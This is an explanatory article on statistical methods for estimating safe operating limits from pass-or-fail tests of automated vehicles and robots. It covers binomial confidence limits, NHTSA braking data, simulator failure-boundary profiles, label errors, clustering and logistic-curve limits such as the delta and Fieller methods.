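# Statistical methods for inferring safety boundaries from pass or fail tests of autonomous vehicles and robots

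## What a pass or fail test can say about a safe limit

Tests of automated vehicles and robots often record only a pass or a fail, such as whether a car stopped short of an obstacle or a robot arm kept hold of its load. Statistical methods for inferring safety boundaries use results from runs at different speeds, gaps or loads to estimate where the machine can operate with an acceptably small chance of failure. Toxicologists worked on the same problem long before automated cars existed. They recorded whether insects survived a dose of poison and wanted to know which doses were harmless.

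Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Suppose an assessor repeatedly drives a car with this system at a stationary dummy car, at various speeds, and records only whether it stops in time. The assessor wants to use these results to estimate the highest speed from which the car will stop.

In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two production cars at a Dutch proving ground. A safety driver held the car at the set speed and steered away if it had not begun braking by the last point at which steering could still avoid the target. A run counted as a success only if the system stopped the car by itself. Every run under standard conditions below 40 km/h succeeded, while results at higher speeds were mixed. The researchers fitted a curve to 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, of which 16 succeeded and 4 failed.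 The estimated odds of failure rose by 3.9% for each extra km/h, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 5.9% to a rise of 14.7%, so 20 runs were too few to show whether speed affects the odds of failure or to determine the highest safe speed.

### From labels to a limit

In that test, the *failure label* of a run is 1 if the driver had to steer away and 0 if the car stopped. The *test condition*, x, is the set of measured settings for the run, which here means the speed and perhaps also the car's load, the light and the sideways offset of the target. The *failure curve*, p(x), gives the probability that a run under condition x ends in failure. Nobody can observe this curve directly. If p(x) is 20% at 60 km/h, the car stops in four out of five runs at that speed on average, and a single successful stop looks the same as one by a car that never fails.

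A continuous measure, such as the closest distance to the target or the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), would show how narrowly each run passed or failed, so the same number of runs would give more information. But assessors often have only the pass or fail result. Sometimes the rule they apply is itself pass or fail. In other cases, as in the tests by Cellina and colleagues, the driver steers away before a failed run can produce an impact to measure.

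The assessor then chooses a *tolerance*, p0, which is the largest acceptable failure probability per run, or per step for a robot that acts continuously. The *safety boundary* is the set of conditions at which p(x) equals p0, and the safe side is the one with lower p(x). If speed is the only condition and p(x) rises with speed, the boundary is a single speed. For a tolerance of 1%, it is the speed at which p(x) reaches 1%, for example 47 km/h.

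A best guess at the boundary will often be too high, so cautious assessors compute a *conservative limit*. This is an estimated boundary moved towards safety so that it errs on the unsafe side with probability at most Δ. The *confidence* of the procedure is 1 − Δ.

The tolerance and the confidence are easy to confuse because both are percentages. In the claim "with 95% confidence, the car fails in at most 1% of runs at 50 km/h", the 1% is the highest failure rate the claim allows for the car, while the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If many assessors each collected fresh data and computed a limit in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a valid one. More testing can justify higher confidence, but it doesn't change the car's failure rate. The claim also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%. A Bayesian analysis, such as the one *Assessing the Safety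 and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies to road driving, does give a probability for p, but the assessor must first quantify what they believed before the tests.

A limit can be too high, admitting speeds at which the car fails too often and puts people at risk, or too low, excluding speeds at which the car would have done well enough and wasting a useful system. A conservative method bounds only the first error, holding it to Δ. A method that declared every speed unsafe would never make that error but would be useless, so it makes sense to compare conservative methods by how much they permit at the same Δ.

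### Repeated runs at one condition

The simplest case has one condition, say 50 km/h in daylight, and n runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Large values of p make such a record unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

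For large n, this upper limit is close to 3/n. The assessor accepts the condition if the limit is no higher than the tolerance, p0. With p0 at 1%, this requires 299 clean runs, which give a limit of 0.997%, while 298 give a limit just above 1%. Raising the confidence level adds fewer runs than tightening the tolerance. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the requirement from 299 runs to 459, while going from a tolerance of 1% to 0.1% at 95% confidence increases it to 2,995.

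Good cars can also miss this requirement. A car with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerated rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

When failures do occur, the exact binomial limit, also known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, extends the same reasoning. With k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability Δ:

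Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = Δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Setting k to zero recovers the earlier formula. "Exact" means that the limit uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are few. Because k moves in whole steps, the true confidence is usually a little above the stated one. For a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 299 runs to 473, and two failures raise it to 628.

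Real test programmes fall far short of these numbers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published results for several cars in its rule on automatic emergency braking. For four of them, the table gives the number of runs in which the car touched a stationary test target in daylight, without the driver braking. A dash means the testers made no runs.

| Speed (km/h) | Toyota Corolla Hybrid | Mazda CX-90 | Ford F-150 Lightning | BMW iX |
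|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 40 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 50 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | – |
| 70 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| 80 | 0 of 5 | – | – | – |

After five runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 45%. It is 66% after one failure in five runs and 92% after three. Evidence of danger builds up much faster than evidence of safety. A car with a true failure rate of 1% would touch the target at least once in five runs only 4.9% of the time, so a single failure by contact is enough to reject the 1% claim at the usual 5% level.

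NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule requires cars to avoid contact in tests at speeds up to 100 km/h. In November 2026 the agency proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply, two years later than planned. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

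European-style approval uses even fewer runs per condition. UN Regulation No. 152, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces, prescribes two runs for each combination of speed and load, with one repeat if one of them fails. For passenger cars the stationary-target speeds are 20, 40 or 42 (depending on load) and 60 km/h. The criterion for failure depends on the speed, and at 60 km/h the car may hit the target and still pass if the impact speed is at most 35 km/h. Across all the car-to-car tests, no more than 10% of runs may fail. The listed speeds and loads make ten combinations, including those with a moving target, so a car can fail two runs in 22 and still meet the count requirements. If runs are independent, a car that fails one run in ten at every combination would meet them about 58% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak protection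 against the dangerous error, though the regulation also requires an analysis of each failed run and documents showing reliable performance.

All these figures assume that runs are independent. That is doubtful on a track, because low sun, a dirty sensor or hot brakes can persist from one run to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns: the probability that a run fails, and the probability that it fails given that the previous one did. If these are 1% and 50%, failures come in clusters with long clean stretches between them, and the chance of 299 clean runs is about 22%, compared with 5% if runs were independent. Getting it down to 5% would take about 590 runs.

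The formulas also assume that the assessor fixed n in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure could eventually get 299 passes in a row from a car that fails well over 1% of the time.

For very rare events, a test needs impractically many miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* considers a claim of at most 8.72 deaths per billion miles. Under the zero-failure formula, with each mile counted as a run, supporting that claim takes about 344 million miles without a death. In the more realistic case where deaths do occur, it takes nearly 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected, according to a RAND study the paper cites.

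### Why conditions have to share evidence

Finding a safe limit requires testing under more than one condition. Eight speeds, two loads, two light levels and two sideways offsets make 64 combinations. At 299 clean runs each, the total is 19,136 runs. Even that is too few if the assessor wants 95% confidence that all 64 verdicts are valid together, because the chances of error add up across the verdicts. Dividing Δ equally among the combinations raises the requirement to 712 clean runs each, or 45,568 in all. The whole campaign by Cellina and colleagues, with two cars and two driver-assistance functions, came to 123 runs. Even after 45,568 runs, an assessor who had tested at 40 and 50 km/h but no speed between them would still know nothing about 45 km/h.

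Test results at one condition can be evidence about other conditions only if we assume something about the failure curve p(x), the probability of failure at condition x. Without such an assumption, that probability could be zero at every tested speed and 100% in between.

The mildest common assumption is monotonicity, which means that the failure probability p(x) never falls as speed rises. Under it, the Toyota's clean runs at 80 km/h also count as evidence of safety at 10 km/h. If p is the failure probability at 10 km/h, every run has at least that chance of failing, so the chance of 30 clean runs is at most (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper limit at 10 km/h drops from 45% to 9.5%. At 50 km/h, where 20 runs at that speed or above count, the limit is 14%. At 80 km/h it stays at 45% because no runs were faster. Even with this assumption, none of these limits is close to a 1% tolerance.

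Stopping distance grows with speed, which is a good physical reason to expect more failures at higher speeds. The Ford's results fit this expectation. In its failed runs at 60 km/h it hit the target at between 11 and 17 km/h, so it had braked hard but didn't have enough distance to stop. The BMW barely slowed in its failed runs, hitting the target at 9.6 km/h in a run at 10, at 39.2 and 40.3 in runs at 40, and at 49.4 in a run at 50. That looks more like a failure to recognise the target, and such failures needn't become more common with speed. Five runs per speed are too few to show that the BMW's failure rate ever falls as speed increases, because a constant rate would fit its results well enough. But with regenerative braking at its strongest setting, the same model made no contact in 30 runs at up to 80 km/h, which suggests that its failures depended on something other than speed.

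Assuming that p(x) is smooth can also link its values at different speeds. If an assessor assumes that p(x) changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per km/h, an upper limit of 1% at 50 km/h implies an upper limit of 1.5% at 55 km/h. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the curve rises or falls, but does have to set a maximum rate of change, which can rarely be determined from the labels alone.

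A fixed curve shape is the strongest of the usual assumptions and needs the least data. Logistic regression, which Cellina and colleagues used, describes the whole failure curve with two numbers, so every run at every speed helps to estimate both. The choice of curve matters most at untested speeds. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) used a logistic curve to extend estimates of crash avoidance from the tested speeds to all others, for systems that protect cyclists and pedestrians. The curve fit three of the study's four algorithms but not the fourth, for which the researchers used a polynomial.

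## Defining the test conditions and what counts as a failure

A failure curve depends on what the assessor counted as a failure and what the assessor measured, so the same car can have several curves and several boundaries. For example, in 36 simulated runs, a driving program called TF++ met a vending machine standing partly in its lane, always with enough room to get past. TF++ passed cleanly in 8 runs, stopped in 25 and hit the machine in 3. Its failure rate was therefore 8% if only contact counts as a failure, but 78% if anything other than a clean pass does.

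*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, November 2026) is a study of "failure-boundary profiles". It reports tests of seven driving agents (programs that control a simulated car) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Six agents are neural networks. The seventh, called the "expert", follows hand-written rules and reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator. Each of seven scenario families varies one factor, such as the width of a gap or the time between oncoming cars, and keeps the rest of the scene the same. Each family has 10 to 14 variants. With two exceptions, every agent drove every family, using three traffic seeds (numbers that set the simulator's random traffic) per variant.

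### What the axis leaves out

Two of the families share an axis, the free width of a corridor in metres. In one, the agent drives between two parked cars, and in the other, between a vending machine and some street barriers. SimLingo, an agent that uses a vision-language model, needed the most width of any agent to pass the parked cars cleanly at least half the time (3.38 m), but the least at the barriers (2.44 m). HiP-AD, which drives with six cameras, needed 2.51 m at the parked cars and 2.85 m at the barriers. An assessor who tested SimLingo only at the barriers and applied the result to parked cars would underestimate the width it needs by 0.94 m.

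In another family of tests, the researchers kept the geometry fixed and changed only the roadside object. TFv6, the best neural network overall, failed to get past a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, and passed the other twelve objects every time. Four failures in 42 runs are weak evidence, but they fit the BMW's results in NHTSA's braking tests, where failures seemed to depend on something other than speed. If the assessor leaves such a factor out of x, the failure curve is an average over whatever mix of objects or settings the tests included.

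The axis should also show the values that occurred in the run, which may differ from those the assessor requested. In the oncoming-traffic families, short gaps between cars grew longer when traffic was congested, so Bulat and colleagues measured the gaps from recordings rather than using the nominal settings.

Some natural choices of axis don't order the tests by difficulty. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that denser traffic can lower the risk because it moves more slowly. They also question the assumption that a system that passes a hard test would pass easier ones. They checked eight open autopilots for this property and for a related kind of consistency within a manoeuvre, and most fell short. Clean runs at 80 km/h therefore may not be evidence that a system is safe at 10 km/h.

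### Attempting a gap and getting through it

Bulat and colleagues took two yes-or-no results from each run. *Commitment* is the probability that the agent tries to get through, and *competence* is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. If anything but a clean pass counts as a failure, the failure probability p(x) is one minus competence. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each set of results and placed a boundary where the curve crosses one half. When all the failures lay on one side of all the passes, they used the midpoint between the two neighbouring variants where the result changed, instead of fitting a curve.

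They also certified in advance what the agent should do at each width. A corridor counts as passable if it is at least 2.30 m wide and blocked if it is narrower. That threshold is the car's 1.84 m body width plus 0.23 m on each side for mirrors and clearance. The Fail2Drive benchmark instead checks whether the expert can get through. Under that check, the whole vending-machine family would have counted as blocked, because the expert hit the machine in all 36 of its runs.

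The parked cars left a corridor of between 0 and 3.64 m, and four of the twelve widths were blocked. Six of the agents did as follows:

| Agent | Commitment boundary (m) | Competence boundary (m) | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score on blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 | 3.14 | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 | 2.79 | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 | 2.51 | 11 | 39.2 |
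| BridgeDrive | none | 2.90 | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | none | 3.38 | 0 | 52.2 |

TFv6's boundaries are 2 cm apart, so it rarely attempted a gap it couldn't clear. BridgeDrive and SimLingo have no commitment boundary because they attempted every width, including the fully closed corridor. BridgeDrive also pushed a parked car out of position.

The driving score in the last column is CARLA's usual measure, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. An agent that correctly stops at a closed corridor doesn't finish the route, so it loses points for the right decision. SimLingo never stopped and scored higher than every agent that did. A pass or fail label based on reaching the destination has the same fault, since a correct stop counts as a failure.

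To credit correct refusals, the researchers computed *decision accuracy*, the average of the clean-pass rate on passable variants and the stop rate on blocked ones. The expert scored 0.74 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6 scored 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68), modestly above the 0.50 that an agent would score by always stopping. BridgeDrive had the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26, although its driving score was one of the higher ones.

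This average covers only three families, the parked cars and two with oncoming traffic, because the others have no variants where the agent should stop. In traffic, the certificate is a convention that counts a gap as usable if it lasts as long as the car needs to cross from rest, plus a margin of 0.5 seconds. Of 29 gaps in which the agent should have waited, the expert waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other networks at none. The researchers also varied the margin from 0 to 1 second and, separately, counted the widest blocked corridor as passable. The top two and bottom two agents kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed.

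The same method worked for a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, a robotics simulator, with three families of narrowing aisles and five runs per gap. The robot's navigation network, X-Mobility, passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs at passable gaps. At blocked gaps, it stopped in all 15 runs in one family and in none in the other two. After the researchers retrained the whole network on demonstrations, it passed every passable gap but no longer stopped at any blocked one. In the family where it used to stop, all 15 runs at blocked gaps now ended in contact. An assessor who counted only clean passes would have recorded a great improvement and missed that the robot no longer stopped at blocked gaps.

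### Takeovers, near misses and blame

On a real road or track, a safety driver often acts before any contact. The assessor can count the takeover as a failure, as in the braking trial by Cellina and colleagues, but the label then depends partly on the driver. A nervous driver produces more failures than a relaxed one in the same car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the takeover rate as a safety indicator for this reason, and adds that drivers' ability to supervise changes as the automation improves.

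California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction which stops the system from driving reliably. The new count should be lower even if the cars are no better, so it can't be compared with the old one. The April 2026 rules also require data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), so a stop that avoids a collision can still be reportable.

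Testers can also use simulation to label a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, a robotaxi company, simulates the seconds after a takeover to see what would probably have happened if the driver had not acted. Each takeover can then be labelled as contact or no contact, but the label's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulation models the behaviour of everyone involved, and Waymo notes that future models may give different outcomes.

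A label based only on contact also counts near misses as passes. At the street barriers, TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive together made 42 clean passes in 90 runs. In 15 of these passes the car cleared a barrier by less than 0.13 m, the allowance for its mirrors, and still earned a driving score of 86 to 97. Counting those 15 as failures would leave 27 clean passes and move the boundary to a wider corridor. Graded labels keep more information about how close each run came to a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) separates crashes from near-crashes, in which the smallest time to collision is at most half a second, and from two milder classes. Near-crashes are more common than crashes in most driving, so their rate takes fewer runs to estimate, but the assessor can turn a limit on near-crashes into a limit on crashes only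 if they know how often near-crashes lead to crashes.

Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents from AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous traffic situations, in which other vehicles caused 151 of the accidents. If the safety claim concerns all collisions in traffic, the assessor should count accidents caused by other vehicles, provided that real drivers behave like the simulated ones. If it concerns the tested car's own mistakes, counting them could lead the assessor to reject a good car. The assessor could also make the opposite error and accept a bad car that passed by luck. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light that a car can drive through without changing speed, so passing the test doesn't show whether the car drives carefully or recklessly.

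### Wrong labels and broken scenarios

Even with a good definition, some recorded labels will be wrong. Let a be the chance that someone records a pass as a failure, and b the chance that they record a failure as a pass. The recorded failure rate q(x) is then

q(x) = (1 − b) p(x) + a (1 − p(x)).

Suppose the true failure rate p is 1%, and passes and failures each have a 2% chance of being recorded wrongly. The recorded failure rate is then about 3%, and two thirds of the recorded failures are really passes. The errors don't cancel out because passes greatly outnumber failures. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that, with equal error chances, the bias grows as one class becomes rarer.

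False alarms raise a car's estimated failure rate, and missed failures lower it. If the recorder misses one contact in five and never raises a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate after 299 clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Reducing that limit to 1% requires 373 clean runs.

The pass or fail labels alone usually aren't enough to determine a and b. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2023), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, estimate the error rates together with a regression curve, without verified labels. They must assume that a + b is below 1, because otherwise the same data would fit equally well with the meanings of pass and fail swapped. A more direct remedy is to have someone check a sample of recordings. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) uses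 this kind of validation data to correct the curve. When failures are rare, the sample has to be large. In 1,000 runs with ten failures, two of them recorded as passes, a check of 100 randomly chosen recorded passes would miss both mislabeled failures about four times in five.

Researchers who measure human perception have to account for lapses, which are wrong answers from people who weren't paying attention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes "catch trials", very easy questions whose error rate shows how common lapses are. A tester could likewise include very easy runs, but should be careful about treating failures in them as noise. In NHTSA's tests, the BMW touched the target once in five runs at 10 km/h, and it would have hit a person standing in the target's place.

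Broken scenarios also produce false labels. Bulat and colleagues excluded one variant in which the vending machine fell over before any car arrived and another in which the oncoming cars crashed into each other. Of 23 objects they considered for the roadside test, seven passed every check of the planned layout but then tipped, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started.

Such exclusions are safe only if the reason for them is unrelated to how the tested car performed. Those two defects meet that condition because they arose before the car reached the scene. A third exclusion fails it, because decision accuracy leaves out runs in which the car drives cleanly through a gap certified as blocked. One saved version of an agent called PlanT 2.0 did this three times at a width of 2.07 m, and leaving out those runs raises the agent's stop rate at blocked widths from 3 in 12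 to 3 in 9.

### When the same test gives different results

Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same seed, twice from a byte-identical command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. A label recording only whether contact occurred would therefore have been the same each time. Five repeats of this kind may provide only one sample of whether a crash occurs, although they provide five of what follows it.

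In a larger experiment, CARLA runs diverged much earlier. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the TF++ driving agent ten times in each of 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the runs differed within the first three observations. The number of safety violations varied between repeats in 96 scenarios (43.6%). The failure label flipped in at most those 96, because a change from one collision to two also counts as variation. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least stable results, and the CARLA version used has a known fault in its collision detection, so some of the variation may be label error. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a different driving agent, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

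p(x) should include only the part of this randomness that also occurs in real operation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot for which fluctuating computation times and message delays can change the result of identical tests. A robot at work has such delays too, so a failure rate that includes them is realistic. The order in which a game engine schedules its tasks has no counterpart on the road, so p(x) should exclude its effects.

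Testers sometimes discard tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. This harms boundary estimates, because inconsistent results are expected when the probability of failure is between 0 and 1.

### Counting independent runs

Treating runs as independent draws means assuming that, once x is fixed, one run's result carries no information about another's. Runs that share a site, a vehicle or a traffic seed often violate this. If each cluster contains m runs and the labels of two runs in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then n runs give about as much information about the average failure rate as

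n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 clean runs, 30 at each of ten sites. With ρ at 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent runs, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.8%. With ρ at 1, where every run at a site has the same result, they are worth ten, and the limit is 26%. The assessor can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures and has to take it from other data or assume a cautious value. The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. However many runs one car completes, they can't show how much other cars of the same model differ from it.

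Driving datasets can contain very strong clustering that is easy to miss. *MOVER* (2026) compares versions of a driving planner on 15,357 pairs of an observation and a time horizon. One version has 18 collisions and another has 29. A test that treats the collisions as independent gives a p-value of 0.14. *MOVER* calls even this value optimistic, because one observation can produce collisions at several horizons and consecutive observations come from the same scene.

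A common remedy is to resample whole clusters when computing an interval. *RoboRecover* (2026), a test of how robots recover from errors, does this with 183 groups of related trajectories. Resampling clusters works poorly when there are few of them, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial robot benchmark, gives a similar warning about error estimates that allow for clustering.

The failure-boundary profiles use only three seeds. Bulat and colleagues pooled them and resampled the runs within each variant, which treats every run as independent. But the same three seeds recur at every width, so a seed effect could shift a whole curve without widening its interval. Resampling also can't create a result that never occurred. One version of PlanT 2.0 passed every passable variant and never stopped at a blocked one, so the interval around its decision accuracy of 0.50 has zero length. Yet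 three passes in three runs at one width are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

### Why one half is not a safe limit

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would not turn a profile's boundary into a safe limit. At 2.84 m, TFv6 is as likely to fail to pass cleanly as to succeed. The boundary describes where its behaviour changes, which helps developers compare agents or versions. A tolerance of 1% lies much further out. If a logistic curve has steepness β per metre and crosses one half at x*, the failure probability falls to p0 at

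x* + ln((1 − p0)/p0) / β.

If TFv6's rate of clean passes rose from 50% to 90% over 20 cm of added width, its failure rate would fall to 1% at 3.26 m and 0.1% at 3.47 m. The interval for TFv6's competence boundary, 2.59 to 3.14 m, doesn't provide the margin needed for these lower failure rates. It reflects uncertainty about the width at which half the runs fail, so even its upper end is only a cautious estimate of that width.

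The competence curve is also wrong for a limit on contact, because it counts refusals as failures. Most of TFv6's failures near 2.84 m seem to be refusals, given how close its two boundaries are. TF++ stopped at every blocked width, and its commitment boundary is 12 cm below its competence boundary. Its contacts should therefore be most common between the two boundaries, with few at narrower gaps, where it stops, or at wider ones, where it fits. A logistic curve in width can only rise or fall, so it can't describe this hump in the contact rate. The assessor would have to model the attempt and the contact separately, or limit the claim to widths beyond the hump.

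## Fitting a failure curve and placing a cautious limit on it

When failures become steadily more common as a condition gets harder, an assessor can fit one logistic curve to all the runs. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks adopted such curves after simpler methods proved inadequate. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on how reliably inspections find flaws, describes early attempts to group cracks by size and calculate the fraction found in each group. Wide groups obscured the effect of size, while narrow groups held too few cracks for a reliable rate. An assessor who sorts braking runs into speed bands has the same problem.

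The logistic curve is a *generalised linear model* (GLM), which passes a weighted sum of the test conditions through a fixed curve to get a probability.

### Estimating the curve

Take an invented car that brakes for a stationary target, with speed v in km/h as the only condition. The weighted sum, or *linear predictor*, is b0 + b1v. It can take any value, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so the model needs a *link function* to relate the two. The logit link sets

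ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1v, which gives p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1v)).

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of failure, and each extra km/h multiplies the odds by e^b1. If b0 is −9 and b1 is 0.12, the odds grow by 12.7% per km/h, and the failure probability is 1.5% at 40 km/h and 65% at 80 km/h. Other link functions, such as the probit, give nearly the same curve in the middle but can differ a lot at very small failure probabilities.

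In practice the assessor doesn't know b0 and b1 and has to estimate them from the labels. The usual choice is the pair that makes the recorded results most probable. If run i has label y_i and failure probability p_i, the probability of its result is p_i when y_i is 1 and 1 − p_i when y_i is 0. With the coefficients above, a pass at 40 km/h has a probability of 98.5% and a failure at 80 km/h has one of 64.6%, so the two together have a probability of 63.6% if the runs are independent. The *likelihood* is this product over all the runs. Software maximises its logarithm:

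ln L = Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

At the maximum, small changes in b0 or b1 make no difference to ln L. This gives two equations:

Σ (y_i − p_i) = 0 and Σ v_i (y_i − p_i) = 0.

Under the first, the curve predicts as many failures as actually occurred. Under the second, the speeds of the failed runs add up to the total that the curve predicts. There is usually no formula for the solution, so software starts with a guess and improves it. Rodríguez, in *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, describes the standard procedure. From the current guess, the software computes each run's linear predictor η_i and failure probability p_i, and then a working value

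z_i = η_i + (y_i − p_i) / (p_i(1 − p_i)).

The algorithm fits a straight line to the working values by weighted least squares, giving run i the weight w_i = p_i(1 − p_i). It then recalculates the working values and weights and refits the line, repeating until the coefficients settle. They never settle if a single speed divides all the failures from all the passes (separation), because a steeper curve then always fits better.

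The weights also show how much the data reveal about the coefficients. Their sums form the *information matrix*:

| | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Σ w_i | Σ w_i v_i |
| b1 | Σ w_i v_i | Σ w_i v_i² |

With enough runs, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariance of the two estimates. A run has the greatest weight, 0.25, at a speed where the car fails half the time. Where the car fails 1% of the time, the weight is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. Many runs at speeds where the car almost always passes therefore make the estimated curve only slightly more precise.

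To find the speed at which the failure probability equals the tolerance, p0, the assessor turns the equation round:

v(p0) = (ln(p0 / (1 − p0)) − b0) / b1.

For the invented car, the logit of 50% is 0, so the speed with a 50% chance of failure is 9 / 0.12 = 75 km/h. The logit of 1% is −4.595, so the speed with a 1% chance is (9 − 4.595) / 0.12 = 36.7 km/h.

### Two limits from the same fit

These speeds are best guesses, so the assessor also needs the uncertainty of the fit to set a conservative limit. Suppose the variance of b0 is 4, the variance of b1 is 0.0009 and their covariance is −0.058. The standard errors are 2 and 0.03. The covariance is negative because a steeper curve needs a lower intercept, b0, to pass through the same data. Inverting the covariance matrix gives a total weight of 3.8, so the assessor would need at least 16 runs to get these figures even if every run had the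 maximum weight of 0.25, and in practice many more.

The *delta method* treats the boundary as if it changed in proportion to small errors in b0 and b1. The variance of the estimated speed is then approximately

(Var b0 + 2v Cov(b0, b1) + v² Var b1) / b1²,

where v is the estimate itself. At 36.7 km/h this gives 0.955 / 0.0144 = 66.3, or a standard error of 8.1 km/h. A quantity that follows a bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% limit is 36.7 − 1.645 × 8.14 = 23.3 km/h.

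The other approach is to put an upper limit on the failure curve first and then find where that limit meets the tolerance. At speed v, the linear predictor has the variance

4 − 0.116v + 0.0009v².

The assessor adds 1.645 times the square root of this to −9 + 0.12v. The result is an upper band on the whole curve, and the highest speed at which it stays at or below −4.595 is 15.3 km/h.

The two limits differ by 8 km/h because the uncertainty grows as the speed falls. The standard error of the linear predictor is smallest at 64 km/h, where it is 0.51. It rises to 0.98 at 36.7 km/h, 1.34 at 23.3 km/h and 1.56 at 15.3 km/h. The delta method uses 0.98 throughout, so it understates the uncertainty at 23.3 km/h. With the correct standard error of 1.34, the upper limit on the failure probability at that speed is 1.8%, nearly twice the tolerance.

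That makes the delta limit too optimistic. Suppose the true coefficients are −9 and 0.12, and estimates from repeated test campaigns are normally distributed around them with the variances above. The delta limit would then exceed the true boundary of 36.7 km/h in nearly 10% of campaigns, while the limit from the upper band would exceed it in the intended 5%.

The problem is much smaller near the middle of the curve. For a tolerance of 50%, the delta limit is 66.7 km/h and the band gives 67.8, so the delta method is slightly more cautious. *Fieller's Conf Limits and EC50's* (2005), a mailing-list exchange about doses that affect half the subjects, includes the advice that the delta method agrees closely with a more exact method at 50% but can be "slightly different" below 10%. For a safety tolerance of 1%, the difference can be a third of the limit or more.

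### Fieller, profile-likelihood and bootstrap limits

The more exact method in that exchange is Fieller's. For each candidate speed s, it asks whether the data are compatible with a failure probability of exactly p0 at s. The test statistic is

(b0 + b1s − logit p0) / √(Var b0 + 2s Cov(b0, b1) + s² Var b1).

Fieller's method computes the standard error at the candidate speed, unlike the delta method. The limits are the speeds at which the statistic reaches ±1.645, found by solving a quadratic equation. For the invented car, they are 15.3 and 46.8 km/h. The lower limit equals the one from the upper band because the calculation is the same. The interval extends 21 km/h below the estimate but only 10 km/h above it, whereas a delta-method interval is always symmetric.

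Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, recommend Fieller's method for any ratio of regression coefficients. They note that it gives two finite limits only when the data rule out a zero denominator at the confidence level used for the limits. For a speed boundary, the denominator is the slope b1. The invented car's slope is four standard errors from zero, so the condition holds easily.

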